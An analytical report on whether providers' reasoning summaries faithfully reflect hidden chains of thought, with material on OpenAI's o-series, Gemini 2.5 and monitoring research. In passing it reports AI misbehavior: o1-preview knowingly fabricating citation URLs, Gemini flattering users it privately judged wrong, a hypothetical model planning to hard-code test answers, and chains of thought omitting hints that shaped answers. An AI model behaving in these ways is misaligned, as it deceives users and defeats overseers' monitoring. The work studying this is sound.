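# How faithfully developers' reasoning summaries reflect the raw chains of thought they replace

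## What a reasoning summary is and what it would mean for one to be faithful

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. The raw chain of thought, or trace, is the text exactly as the model generated it. Like other language models, a reasoning model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it.

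OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly hide the raw chain of thought from their users. Users can instead read a reasoning summary, a shorter text that a second model, the summarizer, writes from the raw one. Google calls these texts thought summaries in its developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, and Anthropic calls them summarized thinking. People read the summaries to find out why an answer went wrong, and some researchers use them as data. Both uses depend on summary fidelity, which is how well the summary reports the content of the raw chain of thought.

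### Between the model and the reader

A trace is ordinary text. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) illustrates this in *What Is Reasoning* with GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. GPT-OSS writes a marker, then its reasoning, then more markers, then its answer. Software uses the markers to separate the reasoning and the answer into two streams. Anyone who runs an open-weight model like this can read both. With a closed model, which runs only on computers the provider controls, the reasoning goes to a summarizer and the user sees the summary.

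The trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. The model takes each part of the trace as input when it generates the next, so it can build on earlier results, and its answer draws on the whole trace.

The summary plays no part in producing the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to this feature of its Claude models, describes the arrangement most plainly. A different model from the one the customer requested writes the summary, and the thinking model never receives it. In a multi-turn conversation, the customer's software sends back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and Claude continues from that. Customers pay for the tokens in the full reasoning, so the billed token count does not match the summary they see.

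A bad summary therefore cannot make the answer worse. Nor is a good answer evidence of a good summary, since different models wrote them. Readers can easily forget that the writers are different, because summaries are often in the first person. For example, OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The summarizer wrote it, but its "I" refers to the reasoning model, which is described as "looking at a straightforward question" and wanting to keep the reply brief.

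### Two links

Two links connect what a model computes to what a user reads. The first runs from the computation inside the network to the raw chain of thought. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how well the raw chain of thought reports what actually produced the answer. The second link runs from the raw chain of thought to the summary. Fidelity is how well the summary matches the raw chain of thought. The two properties are easy to confuse because "faithfulness" in everyday use covers both, and because specialists in automatic summarization use the same word for a summary's agreement with its source.

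A chain of thought is an imperfect record of the model's computation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

Some reasoning may never appear in the text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model as a looped Transformer, a network that runs its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times without producing text between passes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model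 as less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

Models without an announced loop also appear to do some computation that their text doesn't show. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer four-digit multiplication problems immediately, without writing out any steps. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% when they put the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer, even though those numbers carry no information about the problem. These gains are small compared with those from a real chain of thought, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025)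 argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that complex problems often require a model to put its reasoning into words. This is the main reason the raw text matters, and therefore why it matters how a summarizer changes it.

These findings don't show whether a summary is faithful to its trace. A summary could accurately report an unfaithful trace or mostly invent its account of a faithful one. But losses from reasoning to trace and from trace to summary multiply. Young also ran a keyword count, which found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts and only about 28.6% of answers. If a user sees a summary instead of the thinking text, and the summarizer keeps half of the acknowledgments (a made-up figure), about 44% of summaries will contain one. If the summarizer keeps none, the user can find acknowledgments only in the answers, about 28.6% of which contain one.

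### Paraphrase, omission, distortion, sanitization

The table gives an invented example of each kind of change a summarizer can make to the trace. In every example, a programmer has asked a model to repair a calendar program.

| Change | Definition | Raw chain of thought | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same content in other words | "Breaks on Feb 29, loop never checks for leap years" | "The loop does not handle leap years." |
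| Omission | Something in the trace that the summary leaves out | "Rewrote the loop, two other tests fail now, undo" | (nothing) |
| Distortion | Something the summary states that the trace does not say, or says differently | "Maybe the time zone setting causes the second error?" | "The time zone setting causes the second error." |
| Sanitization | Deliberate removal or softening of content the provider does not want shown | "This code is garbage" | "The code could be clearer." |

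Paraphrase is harmless and unavoidable in a summary. Sanitization differs from the other changes because it is defined by intent. Dropping an insult to save space is omission, but dropping it because the summarizer's instructions forbid rudeness is sanitization, and the two summaries may be identical. A reader with both the trace and the summary cannot always tell which happened without also seeing the summarizer's instructions, or a pattern across many summaries that is too regular to be an accident.

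Omission can also distort. Shortening "works on the three dates I tried" in the trace to "works" in the summary only removes words, but the result is a claim the model never made. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models broadened the conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalizations.

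The distortion to worry about most in a reasoning summary is probably the guess that becomes a fact, since so much of a trace consists of guesses that the model goes on to test and often to drop. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied the general phenomenon. Let c(x) stand for how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in certainty is then

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text),

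and a positive δ means that the rewriting has inflated the claim. Five models paraphrased or rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. Averaged over the tasks, the models shifted the certainty of 30% to 49.4% of sentences, depending on the model, and most of them were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one case a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease among several possible explanations for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Better prompts reduced the shifts but did not remove them.

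These experiments did not test any provider's reasoning summaries, and a sentence about an X-ray is very different from a reasoning trace, so we shouldn't assume the same rates apply. They do give a reason to expect a summarizer to state some guesses as facts, even if nobody designed it to mislead.

### Coverage and support

To put numbers on fidelity, an evaluator can break both texts into single statements and match them up. Two fractions come out of this:

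Coverage = statements in the trace that the summary reports ÷ all statements in the trace

Support = statements in the summary that the trace backs ÷ all statements in the summary

Omissions lower coverage, and distortions lower support. Both measures closely resemble ones used in research on automatic summarization. *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark, scores "completeness", the share of the source's key facts that a reader can infer from the summary, and "faithfulness", the share of summary sentences that are factually correct. Faithfulness in this sense is similar to support and is unrelated to chain-of-thought faithfulness.

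Suppose the trace for the calendar program contains 40 statements and the summary contains 10. Eight of the ten match eight distinct statements in the trace. Another describes checking the program's documentation, a step that appears nowhere in the trace. The last presents the guess about the time zone as a fact. Coverage is therefore 8/40, or 20%, and support is 8/10, or 80%.

Neither support nor coverage means much alone. A summary of one accurate sentence would have support of 100% and coverage of 2.5%, so a provider that quoted only support would be rewarding brevity. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) makes the complementary point that a complete summary may still be inconsistent with its source.

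The figures also depend on the counting rules. If a lenient judge accepts the time zone sentence as a report of the guess, coverage rises to 22.5% and support to 90%. A summary sentence that merges three steps of the trace counts three times toward coverage but only once toward support. Judgments of certainty are probably the hardest to make consistently. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two sentences sounded more certain, agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). It is reasonable to count guesses presented as facts separately, because an average could hide these errors. The checklist for judging summaries in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a separate question on whether the summary presents a hypothesis or speculative idea as an established fact.

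### Whose question the summary has to answer

Coverage of 20% can be enough, depending on which eight of the 40 statements the summary includes. The traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, as Ronacher points out, and few readers want every statement. Evaluators of ordinary summaries list the key facts and ignore the rest. *FineSurE* (2024), an automatic method of this type, matches each key fact to the summary and shows which ones are missing. The key facts in a reasoning trace, though, are hard to identify without knowing who the summary is for. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, argued that the evaluation of any summary has to take its purpose into account, along with the nature of the input and the output.

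The calendar program shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10 of the 40 statements describe how to make the repair, and all eight statements in the summary come from those 10. The summary then leaves out the other 30, of which 29 are false starts, guesses and repetition, and one is "the tests only look at three dates, I could just return the right answers for those".

A programmer who wants to check the method needs the 10 statements about it and gets eight, so coverage for that purpose is 80%. The two unsupported sentences could still mislead, but the summary is a usable account of the repair. An auditor who wants to know whether the model thought about cheating needs one statement, the remark about the tests, which the summary omits, so coverage for that purpose is zero. Overall coverage is 20% in both cases. Including the remark would have raised it by only 2.5 percentage points, but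 would have given the auditor everything they needed.

Such auditors exist, and the raw text is valuable to them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring chains of thought for misbehavior could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The definition of monitorability that Pachocki and colleagues use is relative to a question, since it concerns how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. A trace can therefore be easy to monitor for one kind of behavior and hard for another, and the same should hold for a summary.

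A rough calculation shows how much an auditor can conclude from a summary with nothing suspicious in it. If a summarizer picked 8 of the 40 statements at random, it would include a single remark about cheating one time in five. If five of the statements mentioned cheating, it would include at least one of them about 69% of the time. Real summarizers presumably do not pick at random. One that keeps whatever looks central to the task may leave out a passing thought about the tests as a digression, so the auditor's chance of seeing it would be lower than one in five. One instructed to preserve such remarks could do far better. Anthropic tells developers that its summarization "preserves the key ideas of Claude's thinking process". That could be true of the ideas a programmer needs even if the summary omits the remark an auditor is looking for.

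## OpenAI's o-series: a summarizer trained to leave content out

OpenAI released o1-preview, the early version of its first o-series reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of its chain of thought, while developers using the API saw no reasoning. The launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), printed o1-preview's chains of thought for several showcase problems and explained why users would not see the rest.

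### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

OpenAI said it hid the raw chain of thought partly to keep the option of monitoring it. If the chain of thought is faithful and legible, OpenAI argued, the company can use it to "read the mind" of the model, and might one day check it for signs that the model is manipulating a user. This works only if the model can express its thoughts in unaltered form, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. The resulting text might be unfit to show, and OpenAI did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without elaborating.

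The case for monitoring is a reason not to train the trace to look good, but it isn't by itself a reason to hide it, since OpenAI could show users the untrained trace. Hiding it follows only if the company refuses to display text that it has not trained to be presentable. Even then, OpenAI could have shown most traces and withheld those that a content filter flagged, an option the announcement does not discuss. This would have worked well for mathematics, for example. But traces would be missing on sensitive questions, which users might take for censorship, and rivals could copy everything that passed the filter. Competitive advantage may therefore have mattered more than its brief mention suggests, but OpenAI did not rank its reasons.

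It is also unclear how much policy training shaped the chain of thought. Earlier in the same announcement, OpenAI credits o1-preview's better safety scores to "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought". This seems to conflict with the statement that it cannot train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. Both could be true if OpenAI taught the model to recall the rules and reason about them, but never penalized it for what it wrote while reasoning. If the chain of thought was never trained to be polite or harmless, the summarizer probably has more to remove.

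Willison (2024), a developer who builds software on language models, wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* on launch day that he was "not at all happy" with the decision to hide o1's reasoning. He interpreted "competitive advantage" as a wish to stop other companies from training their models on that reasoning. He called it "a big step backwards" to run a complex prompt and have key details of its evaluation hidden. He also found it frustrating that API customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see.

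OpenAI had acknowledged that the decision "has disadvantages". It tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat in its answer any useful ideas from the chain of thought. That does little for a developer in Willison's position, who is debugging a prompt and wants to know where the model misread it, because the ideas most useful for the answer are the ones that worked.

The ChatGPT summaries did contain some information of this kind. Willison quotes a line from the summary of the model's work on a crossword, which Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, had given it. In that line, the model finds that two first letters do not match and considers "CONS" instead of "LIES" for 1 Across. So the summarizer did not remove every sign of a mistake, but readers could not tell how many other revisions it had left out.

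### A more detailed summary for o3-mini

In February 2025, OpenAI gave users of a newer model, o3-mini, a fuller account of its reasoning. Users had previously seen only a high-level overview, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 displayed its reasoning. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that having only an overview made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* quotes OpenAI's post on X, which announced an "updated chain of thought in OpenAI o3-mini for free and paid users".

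Despite that wording, the new text was still a summary. "These aren't the raw CoTs [chains of thought] but it's a big step closer," wrote Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had added a step in which the model reviews its reasoning, "removing any unsafe content" and simplifying complicated ideas (*OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process*, 2025). The same step lets non-English speakers read the text in their own language.

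This is an open description of sanitization, but users can't learn from it how much the step removes or whether the summary marks the omissions. Simplification and translation carry a different risk, since either can turn a hedged claim into an unqualified one.

The update also showed that the earlier summaries were short by choice rather than because of a technical limit, since OpenAI made them more detailed without replacing o3-mini. The longer summaries probably had higher coverage, but they may not have had higher support, because a longer text also has more room for errors.

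### What the safety tests counted

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. The cards contain a few figures on how well the summarizer keeps out unwanted content. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, released with o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) treats the summaries as another way text that violates its policies could reach users, so it "trained the summarizer model away from producing disallowed content".

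To test the result, OpenAI gave o1-preview the prompts from its standard refusal evaluation. These include requests for hateful content and criminal advice, which the model should refuse. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not.

This figure counts only the disallowed summaries that accompanied acceptable answers, so the share of all summaries with disallowed content could be higher. In the same card, o1-preview's answers to these prompts scored 0.995 on "not_unsafe", the share of outputs in which an automated grader finds no violation of OpenAI's policy. About 0.5% of answers were therefore unsafe. If every one of them came with an unsafe summary, the total would be 0.5% + 0.06% = 0.56%. The share of summaries with disallowed content was thus between 0.06% and 0.56%, which is low in either case.

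OpenAI also checked for regurgitation, the reproduction of training data. It used prompts that ask the model to regurgitate, which the model should refuse, and found no improper regurgitation in the summaries.

These tests check whether a summary is safe to show, not whether it matches the trace. If the model works out part of a recipe for a poison in its trace and then refuses to answer, a summary that accurately reports the recipe fails the test. A blank summary passes, as does one that falsely describes the model as looking up the history of poisons. OpenAI describes the 0.06% as cases where the summarizer "introduced additional harmful content", but the figure includes harmful content copied from the trace as well as content the summarizer invented. Only the invented content distorts the trace, since the copied content is accurate even though OpenAI does not want users to see it.

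Critics of the card soon complained about a missing number. OpenAI reported how often the summaries contained disallowed content but gave no matching figure for the raw chains of thought. Without it, nobody outside the company can work out how much the summarizer removes. Imagine 10,000 prompts with safe answers and six offending summaries, all of which repeat something from the trace:

- If 10 of the 10,000 traces contained disallowed content, the summarizer cleaned up 4 of them, or 40%.
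- If 1,000 of the traces contained it, the summarizer cleaned up 994, or 99.4%.

Both cases give the published 0.06%. If 10 traces were bad, sanitization would be so rare that most users could ignore it, but if 1,000 were, about one summary in ten on these prompts would deliberately leave something out. The missing figure would also have let readers test OpenAI's reasons for hiding the trace. If raw traces hardly ever contained anything objectionable, there would be much less reason to worry about an unaligned chain of thought.

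OpenAI also had the material to test how faithful its summaries were. For the same card, it used GPT-4o, an earlier model, to check 102,443 of o1-preview's chains of thought and answers for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 811. In 389 of these, o1-preview had given false information and its chain of thought contained evidence that it knew the information was false.

In one example from the card, a user who has been discussing brownie recipes asks for more references. The trace contains a reminder that the model "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones", and the answer is a list of invented sources with links. The card shows the request, parts of the trace and the answer, but not the summary a ChatGPT user would have seen. A summary that kept the reminder would have warned the user that the links were made up. OpenAI could have checked all 389 summaries for evidence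 of this kind and published the percentage that kept it, without releasing any traces.

### Later summarizers

When OpenAI released the full o1 model in December 2024, it kept the same summarizer and repeated the earlier results in the new system card (OpenAI, 2024). The 0.06% in that card still comes from o1-preview's completions. OpenAI argued that the old tests were indicative of the risks because the summarizer had not changed. This is reasonable for the summarizer itself, but the traces now came from a different model. At that time, o1 produced no summaries for requests that included images.

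Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes reports, instead used a second, "custom-prompted" o3-mini to summarize its chains of thought, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The card's description of the summarizer does not include the prompt, whose written instructions would show much of what the summarizer is supposed to leave out. OpenAI writes that it put this summarizer through its standard safety evaluations, but the card's tables on disallowed content list scores only for the models that write the answers.

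The April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that the summarizer for both models scored 0.95 on "not_unsafe" in the standard refusal evaluation (OpenAI, 2025). The metric here covers every summary, regardless of the answer, so about 5% of summaries violated OpenAI's policy.

The o3 figure covers all summaries, while the 0.06% for o1-preview covers only those that accompany a safe answer. The two can still be roughly compared. o3's answers scored 0.98 or higher in every category of the evaluation, so at most about 2% of them were unsafe. Even if all of those came with unsafe summaries, roughly 3% of completions would still have had an unsafe summary next to a safe answer, about 50 times the rate for o1-preview. The published scores are rounded, so the true figure could be nearer 2%, and OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grader in the meantime. Still, the gap is large enough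 that it probably reflects a real change.

The card does not explain the rise. One plausible cause is the longer style of summary that OpenAI had introduced for o3-mini two months before. A summary that reports more of the trace has more chances to report something disallowed, so the safety score may have fallen partly because coverage rose. The newer summarizer may also have been worse at omitting what OpenAI wanted left out, or may have made up more, and the score of 0.95 is consistent with all three explanations.

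The test prompts were also not especially hard, and the o3 summarizer failed on an evaluation where the answers themselves seldom did. A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the company's standard set of disallowed-content prompts "relatively saturated", because recent models answered them almost perfectly.

In April 2026 OpenAI added a section on chains of thought to the web version of the o3 card. OpenAI tested how well another model, acting as a monitor, could infer safety-relevant facts about a model's behavior from only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs. OpenAI did not include a monitor that read only the summary. A company that has both texts could easily add one, which would show how much of the chain of thought's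 value for monitoring survives summarization. The one known side-by-side comparison for an OpenAI model concerns the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the API returns now

Developers who use the API can now request a summary with a setting that accepts the values "auto", "concise" and "detailed". According to OpenAI's guide, quoted in a reply to JD42 in the developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, different models support different settings, and "auto" selects the most detailed summarizer available for the model. This implies that OpenAI runs more than one summarizer, so a measurement of fidelity on one model or with one setting may not hold for another.

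No API setting returns the raw chain of thought. In its current guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most work, OpenAI says that reasoning items "remain opaque" and that the API does not return their text. A developer can send these items back with the next request so the model can continue from where it stopped. If OpenAI is not storing the conversation, the items contain the reasoning in encrypted form.

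By default, models released before GPT-5.6 ignore reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, whereas GPT-5.6 models use whatever earlier reasoning is available. This makes omissions from the summaries more serious. Suppose the model assumes on the first turn that a program will only run on one kind of computer, and the summary leaves this out. The assumption can still affect the code the model writes on the fifth turn, and a developer who rereads every summary will not find it.

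Customers can pay for reasoning and receive no answer if the model reaches its token limit while it is still reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models. Requesting a summary also doesn't guarantee that any summary text comes back, according to the documentation of Vercel, whose software connects developers to OpenAI and other providers.

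### Empty summaries in 30 court cases

A study of legal reasoning shows how often this can happen. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 30 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court would find a violation.

The researchers tried three prompts. One described only the task, one added a step-by-step method from a legal expert, and one used a method the model had extracted from the court's official guide. Many of the reasoning summaries were empty.

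| Prompt | Empty summaries | Mean billed reasoning tokens | Mean tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 50% | 1,709 | 1,341 |
| Expert's method | 20% | 2,016 | 963 |
| Method from the court's guide | 7% | 3,550 | 1,230 |

The token averages cover 22 of the 30 cases. The percentages appear to cover all 30, since they correspond to 15, 6 and 2 cases. With every prompt, the model's hidden reasoning was longer on average than its visible answer.

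An empty summary has zero coverage, and its support is undefined because it contains no statements to check. An evaluator who averaged support over many summaries would have to skip the empty ones, and could therefore report an excellent score for a summarizer that often returned nothing. An empty summary would also pass each of OpenAI's safety tests.

Raina and colleagues graded only the final assessments. They did not evaluate the summaries, even those that contained text, because they regarded a summary as "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning, with nothing reliable to score. They also warn that a fluent assessment may give reasons that did not produce the decision. This is a serious limitation in a legal setting, where the reasons for a judgment matter as much as the outcome.

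It is uncertain why the summaries were empty, but a software fault may have caused it. In the forum thread, JD42 reported that "concise" summaries had been coming back empty since March 27, while the "auto" and "detailed" settings still worked. The person who replied reproduced the problem on three models, including GPT-5.4. Raina and colleagues may have run into the same fault. They used GPT-5.4 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and their list of model settings does not include one for summaries. But a fault that emptied every summary would not explain their results, because 93% of the summaries were intact with the prompt based on the court's guide.

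Deliberate withholding does not explain the pattern well either. A summarizer trained to avoid disallowed content might return nothing for the more sensitive cases, such as one in which the applicant was in prison for membership of a terrorist organization. But the researchers used the same cases with all three prompts, so the subject matter alone cannot account for a drop from 50% to 7%.

The length of the reasoning fits better. Prompts that led to more reasoning also led to fewer empty summaries, which is consistent with a summarizer that skips short traces. As a rough check, if a summary appeared only when the reasoning exceeded about 1,700 tokens, and token counts followed a bell curve with the study's averages and spreads, about 50%, 32% and 9% of summaries would be empty for the three prompts. The actual figures were 50%, 20% and 7%, a fairly good match given only 30 cases per prompt.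 However, the cutoff comes from the 50% figure, so only the other two figures test the idea, and a difference in what the model wrote under each prompt could also have produced this pattern. Anyone with API access could test the idea more directly by running a few hundred prompts of varying difficulty with a fixed summary setting and plotting the share of empty summaries against billed reasoning tokens.

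## Gemini 2.5: the developer protest when raw thoughts were replaced in May 2025

OpenAI let users read o1's raw chain of thought only for a few showcase problems, so for other problems they could only guess what the summaries left out. But from December 2024, users of Google's Gemini models could read the raw chain of thought, which Google calls raw thoughts. On May 20, 2025, Google replaced these with thought summaries, in the same week that Anthropic made a similar change with Claude 4. Developers protested in a long thread on Google's forum, explaining what they had used the raw thoughts for and why the summaries were a poor substitute.

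### How the raw thoughts disappeared

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on December 19, 2024. In its release notes, Google promised that users could watch the model's thought process while it generated a response. Developers could read the thoughts in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out prompts, or receive them through the API, which lets other software call the model.

Raw thoughts disappeared from the API first. In late January 2025, developers in the forum thread *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)* noticed that their programs were receiving only answers. A Google employee saw the same thing and went to ask colleagues about it, so the change seems to have surprised some of the company's staff. On January 31, Deshpande (2025) reported in the thread that 100 queries had returned no thoughts. Google staff then announced that the company had decided to show thoughts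 only in AI Studio. The model would still reason when called through the API, but the reasoning would stay hidden.

| Period | Google AI Studio | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|
| Until late January 2025 | Raw thoughts | Raw thoughts |
| Late January to May 20, 2025 | Raw thoughts | No reasoning text |
| From May 20, 2025 | Summaries | Summaries |

The second change came on the opening day of Google I/O, the company's developer conference. Google's *Gemini 2.5* announcement presented thought summaries in the API as a gain in transparency that would make the models easier to debug. Neither the announcement nor that day's API release notes mentioned that AI Studio users were losing the raw text. Three days later, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) covered the change in one sentence, which said that the raw chains of thought in AI Studio had "been updated with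 the new thought summaries".

By then the forum thread, *Massive Regression*, was well under way. The original poster asked Google to explain why the detailed thinking had vanished, and the post received 107 likes. A staff member confirmed the change the same day and asked developers to share their use cases for raw thoughts. One developer resented this as an invitation to plead for something Google had just taken away. The thread eventually reached 105 replies and about 8,000 views.

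Google gave its two fullest replies later. A product manager for the Gemini API replied before Yiu (2025) posted on May 31, and Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for AI Studio and the API, replied on or after that date.

### What developers had used the raw thoughts for

Developers most often used the raw thoughts to catch a misread prompt. Gemini's thoughts often broke the request into goals, and a poster in *Massive Regression* explained that a misunderstanding could show up there within a paragraph. The user could then rewrite the prompt to rule out that misreading. One developer found that the thoughts very often contained wrong assumptions that the prompt should have prevented, sometimes because the developer had forgotten to supply crucial context. These problems were often not visible in the final answer.

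Another developer described a worse case, in which the model failed to process a document but answered as though it had read it. The trace may be the only evidence of such a failure.

Timing also mattered, because a user who sees a wrong assumption in the first few lines can stop the model and start again. The developer who had complained about missing context used to get something useful within seconds, but now had to wait up to five minutes. Even a perfect summary would not have restored that early view if it arrived only at the end.

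The thoughts also helped developers tune system instructions (standing instructions that accompany every request) and agents (programs in which a model works through many steps and uses tools). Developers usually write such instructions by trial and error. The answer shows whether an instruction worked. When it didn't, the raw thoughts might also show whether the model had considered the instruction and misapplied it or had never taken it into account, and these faults need different fixes. One customer, who needed Gemini to follow custom instructions rigorously, cancelled their subscription because they could no longer see the model going through those instructions.

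A more specialized use of the raw thoughts was deciding what to keep in a long conversation. Each new request normally includes the earlier turns, and old material can distract the model. One developer wanted to know when thousands of tokens of past reasoning were still useful and when they were mostly failed attempts at code and could be deleted. The developer needed to see those failed attempts to decide, but a summarizer would have good reason to leave them out.

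Other developers read the thoughts for criticism of their work. One complained in *Massive Regression* that the current version of Gemini 2.5 Pro praised users too readily, and that its final answer avoided flaws in the developer's work that appeared in its thoughts. Someone replied with an example of such a thought, in which the model notes that the user is clearly wrong but decides to stay polite and offer praise. That poster found such lines instantly helpful as feedback, and the summaries hid them.

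This last loss is the most relevant to fidelity, because the trace and the answer disagree. A summary that followed the answer would look consistent but leave out the disagreement, which the reader most needed to know about. Nobody outside Google could tell whether the summaries dropped such remarks through ordinary omission or sanitization.

Some people read the thoughts to understand the code the model was writing or to get ideas while brainstorming. One poster often found them more helpful than the answer for brainstorming. Another raised a concern about billing, because customers who see only a summary have no text to check the token count against.

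A better summary could have served some of these purposes but not others. To catch a misread prompt, a developer may need only a few sentences on how the model understood the request and what it assumed, provided they arrive early. Criticism of the user's work could also fit in a short summary. But choosing which old passages to delete and counting tokens both require the passages themselves. Several posters argued that no improvement to the summaries would be enough, which is true of these last two uses but less obviously true of the others.

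### The summaries they objected to

Developers described the summaries as a running commentary with little content. One *Massive Regression* poster gave the example "I'm now analizing the user's request." Others said the same paragraph appeared two or three times in a row, sometimes word for word.

A summary made up entirely of statements like "the model is analyzing the request" could have perfect support, because nearly every trace supports such statements. Measuring coverage would reveal the problem only if the evaluator did not count a vague sentence as reporting the specific thoughts behind it.

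The repetition may come from the way Google produces summaries. According to Google's current API guide, streamed responses include "rolling, incremental summaries during generation". A summarizer that describes each piece of the trace as it arrives could easily write nearly the same paragraph twice if the model keeps returning to the same point. This is a guess, because Google has not explained how it divides the trace.

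A few complaints went beyond vagueness. One developer wrote in *Massive Regression* that the summaries were often plain wrong, because the smaller model writing them misinterpreted the main model's reasoning. The developer had stopped reading them. Such distortion would be more serious than omission, since a false summary can send a developer looking for a bug in the wrong place. Another user reported that the thinking often vanished in Chinese conversations, which resembles the empty summaries that Raina and colleagues later received from GPT-5.4.

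Google's forum staff soon conceded in *Massive Regression* that the current summaries "aren't providing the depth and nuance you need", especially for debugging prompts and checking Gemini's assumptions. They asked which aspects of the raw thoughts had been most useful.

### Google's case

Kilpatrick made the fullest defense in a long reply in *Massive Regression*. He granted that raw thoughts were clearly valuable and that some uses required them. He then addressed Google's three products separately.

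For the Gemini app, the company's consumer chatbot, he considered summaries a real improvement. He said Google was building the app as a universal assistant, and only a very small percentage of its users would ever read the thoughts. He gave no figure, but the claim is plausible, since a person asking for a recipe has little use for thousands of words of reasoning.

For the API, he pointed out that developers had received no reasoning text for months. Summaries let them follow the model's reasoning automatically across many requests, for example by searching thousands of summaries for a recurring mistake. This was an improvement on what the API had offered the day before. Google staff made the same case in *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, where they directed developers who had lost the raw thoughts to the summaries in a new preview model. But in January the API had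 returned the full text, and several people in the protest thread objected that API customers had been asking for raw thoughts.

For AI Studio, Kilpatrick wrote that developers' reasons for wanting raw thoughts made perfect sense, and that restoring them was "something we can explore". He added that raw thoughts might become a critical requirement for all AI systems as models did more in their reasoning, because people would need to trace what the systems had done.

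His arguments for the app and the API are reasonable, but they don't explain why Google removed the raw text from AI Studio. Developers were the main users of that site, and according to Kilpatrick, Google had kept raw thoughts there for their benefit when it removed them from the API. A poster in *Massive Regression* asked him why Google was removing them now and why it didn't leave a switch. The product manager replied only that teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons.

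Many posters suspected that Google wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one using the stronger model's output. Tech Issues Today noted that Kilpatrick focused on user experience and plans for the API in his reply and did not address this theory. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that competitors can use raw traces in this way. OpenAI had publicly listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Concern about distillation therefore probably played some part in Google's decision, though the company did not confirm this in the thread.

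If it did, that limits how good the summaries could become. One developer asked Google's product manager how the company could give developers detailed information without also giving it to competitors. The two aims conflict, but perhaps less than they seem to. A competitor wants the steps that lead to a correct solution, while a developer with a faulty prompt mostly wants to know how the model interpreted the request. A summarizer could report that interpretation almost word for word and compress the rest.

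Developers also proposed ways to control who could see the full text. Google could check the identity of customers who wanted it, restrict it to accounts with billing turned on, or allow a limited number of requests for raw thoughts a day. The most popular idea was an optional setting. One poster told Kilpatrick that if Google had introduced summaries as an option, the same people would have been happy to help improve them.

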